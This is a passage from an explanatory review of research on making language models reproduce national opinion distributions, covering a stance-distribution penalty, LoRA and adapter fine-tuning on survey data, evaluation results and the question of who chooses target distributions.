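where s is the outlook that response y expresses and p̂ is the new mix. The factor p̂(s)/p*(s) is the same for every response with the same outlook. The penalty therefore changes how often each outlook appears and leaves the relative probabilities of the responses within it alone. If ordinary RLHF makes a polite argument for a policy three times as likely as a rude one, it stays three times as likely.

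The proof uses the earlier result that any policy π falls short of the best RLHF score by (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*). This divergence has two parts, one for the difference in the mix of outlooks and one for differences within each outlook. The target restricts only the mix, so the best policy keeps the second part at zero.

A second theorem gives the new mix:

p̂(s) ∝ p*(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α, with α = β / (β + η)

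For two outlooks, this is a weighted average of the log-odds. If ordinary RLHF would give one outlook 96% of responses and the target is 60%, that outlook gets about 86% when α is 0.5 and about 66% when α is 0.9.

Under ordinary RLHF, the probability of an outlook with a lower reward falls to zero as β grows. With the new penalty at a fixed strength, every outlook in the target keeps some probability, though it may be small. With an even target and η equal to 1, the split approaches 73% to 27% if one outlook has a reward advantage of 1, and 95% to 5% if the advantage is 3. To keep the mix near the target, a developer must therefore make the penalty strong relative to the rewards.

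The theorems assume that each response expresses exactly one outlook and that the model can produce any distribution. The practical version, stance-distribution matching, departs from the theory more significantly by pooling responses to all prompts on the same value dimension, because estimating the mix for each prompt would take many samples. A model could then meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest. It would show no disagreement on any single question, but matching a national opinion profile requires the right split on each one.

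### A preliminary test

Dierking and colleagues tried the method in two runs on a Llama 3 8B model trained with SFT, using the cultural dilemmas from their earlier experiments. Each run rewarded one pole of one dimension and set a target mix for another dimension. They used GPT-5.6-Luna to judge the outlook of the sampled replies.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded pole | achievement | indulgence |
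| Default probability of the rewarded pole | 43% → 97% | 82% → 91% |
| Dimension with a target | acceptance of hierarchy | individualism |
| KL divergence from the target | 0.58 → 0.24 | 1.12 → 0.67 |

The model's default answers moved almost entirely to the rewarded pole on one dimension, while the mix of answers on the other came closer to its target. In the second run, most of the improvement came from a drop in neutral answers from 24% to 14%. Many of the questions about individualism also concerned indulgence, so the reward worked against the target.

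Two runs are weak evidence, especially without matching runs that leave out the penalty. The same model judged the replies during training and the final results, so some of the improvement may be specific to how that model scores replies.

The method also controls only the model's default responses. Dierking and colleagues did not test whether it preserves steerability, and they note that the theorems don't guarantee that it does. They suggest combining it with recognition training, which restored the models' response to stated principles but mostly left their one-sided defaults in place.

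In theory, each prompt could have its own target, such as the Turkish survey result for a prompt that names Turkey. Penalising the model for missing each prompt's target would train fidelity directly. However, this would require survey results for every training question, and it would be most useful if the model then did well on questions that no survey had covered.

### Training on a population's own answers

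Developers can also train a model on answers from the people it is supposed to represent. Both Zhang and colleagues and Ziaei found that this improved the match with individual respondents but made the answers vary less. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) trained a model only on the groups it represented worst.

Researchers divided World Values Survey respondents in China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They then asked three models how important God is in the life of someone from each group, on a scale from 1 to 10, and measured the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the real ones. The errors could be large. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% answered 10, but the Polish model Bielik 11B answered 5 about 90% of the time.

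For the repair, Czolgowski and Iyasele chose the five groups with the most clearly established errors. They trained the model on these groups' answers to other survey questions, so the question about God was new to it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small added set called an adapter.

Bielik's average error fell by 16.8%, and all five groups improved. But after training, elderly Chinese groups replaced American groups as the five with the highest error. The researchers conclude that the training redistributed the error instead of removing it.

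The Chinese groups could have become the worst matched only because the match with the American groups improved, so the new list alone doesn't prove that the match with the Chinese groups got worse. But a worse match would be unsurprising. The average answer is 6.7 in the United States and 2.8 in China, so an adapter that made every answer more religious would improve the match with Americans and worsen it with Chinese people. The model's default answers would change, but it wouldn't use the country's name any better. Training on several contrasting countries at once would encourage the model to use the name, because the name would help more in predicting the answers.

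The test also covers only one question, which the researchers chose partly because countries differ so much on it. A method that works on that question might be much less effective on questions where the differences are small.

Other projects have also fine-tuned models on opinion surveys. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) cites two, SubPOP and CultureLLM, as evidence that this training can improve a model's cultural alignment. CultureLLM trains a separate adapter for each culture, and Czolgowski and Iyasele credit it with gains on tasks such as detecting offensive language. Those gains show that survey training can help with other tasks, but they don't measure how well a model reproduces a country's split of opinion on a new question.

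### Better answers, wrong differences

Williams and colleagues tested OpinionGPT, a model trained on ordinary writing instead of survey answers. It has a separate adapter for each of eleven groups, trained on posts from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman. They compared ten of these adapters with Microsoft's phi-3, prompted to answer as a member of each group. The groups included Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. Each version answered 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times.

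On individual questions, OpinionGPT came closer to the real distributions than the prompted model did. Williams and colleagues then checked whether answers to different questions were related as they are among people. They calculated each group's average answer to each question and correlated every pair of questions across the ten groups. Neither method fully reproduced the human correlations.

A small made-up example shows how a model can do reasonably well on the first test and fail the second:

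| Share answering yes | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, question 1 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| People, question 2 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Model, both questions | 49% | 50% | 51% |

The model is off by less than seven percentage points on average, but it has not learned how the groups differ. Across the groups, its answers to the two questions have a correlation of +1, while people's have a correlation of −1.

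The correlations are calculated from group averages, so a model that matched every group's distribution exactly would also get every correlation right. OpinionGPT's failure therefore means that its remaining errors distort the differences between groups, which matter most for steering. The failure doesn't show whether a simulated German holds a believable combination of opinions, because the calculation doesn't use combinations of answers from one person. There are only ten groups and they overlap (a German man belongs to two of them), so a few poorly matched groups could affect many of the correlations.

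### New questions, new countries and cost

The remedies differ greatly in cost and in how far their benefits have been shown to extend.

| | Training material | Computing | New questions | New countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum Tuning | 38,800 sequences from many sources | 16 to 30 hours on four A100 GPUs | Better or equal match | Better or equal match on average |
| Stance-distribution matching | 467 prompts, a reward model and a target | About 74,000 sampled replies per run, plus a judge model | Closer to the target mix | Not tested |
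| LoRA on five groups | Under 1,200 question–answer pairs | Under 15 minutes on one GPU | Better match on one question | Chinese groups became the worst matched |
| OpinionGPT | Reddit posts by each group | One adapter per group | Better match than prompting | Needs a new adapter |

Spectrum Tuning has the best evidence of transfer, since it improved or preserved the match on surveys left out of its training data. It takes little compute compared with a model's original training, but it requires the base weights or at least the tuned ones. Outside researchers therefore can't apply it to closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude, and would have to rely on better prompts or on asking the model to write out percentages.

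Preference fine-tuning can also help fix the problem. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe how Jinnai used DPO to teach models commonsense morality. English-language data that reflected Japanese moral norms worked better than Japanese-language data that reflected Western ones. This suggests that DPO can move a model toward a country's outlook if the preferences come from that country, and that translating existing preference data is a poor substitute for collecting new data there.

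### Who would choose the target?

When a prompt names a country, a good survey of that country is an obvious target for the model's answers. Someone still has to decide which survey to use, how to update it and how to handle questions it doesn't cover, but these are mostly factual matters.

A model's default answers have no obvious target. On one survey question, most Russians, but fewer than half of Americans and Turks, favoured a strong economy over a good democracy. If the three countries are weighted equally, the target is 58% for the economy. If they are weighted by population, it is about 53%. If they are weighted by a company's users and nearly all of those users are American, it is about 41%, so the majority favours democracy. Each rule is defensible, and a company could easily pick the one whose result it likes.

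Dierking and colleagues do not settle how developers should choose targets, but their test shows that the choice matters. Neither of their target distributions gave any weight to neutral answers, so training treated a balanced reply as an error. That may suit an experiment about opposing views, but many users would probably prefer a balanced reply from an assistant.

A model that matches the split in opinion on every question could also give opposite opinions to a user who asks the same thing twice. Dierking and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer pooling over many prompts. But pooling can lose the variation on each question, which a researcher needs to simulate a population. One target may therefore be unable to serve both uses, even if the training works perfectly.

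People also hold some opinions that few developers would want a model to express by default. Many Kenyan respondents said that a man is sometimes justified in beating his wife. A model that forecasts Kenyan opinion should report this accurately, but a target for its default answers need not include that view. The theory behind stance-distribution matching covers only outlooks from which a prompt can "reasonably be answered", so someone must first decide which outlooks are reasonable.
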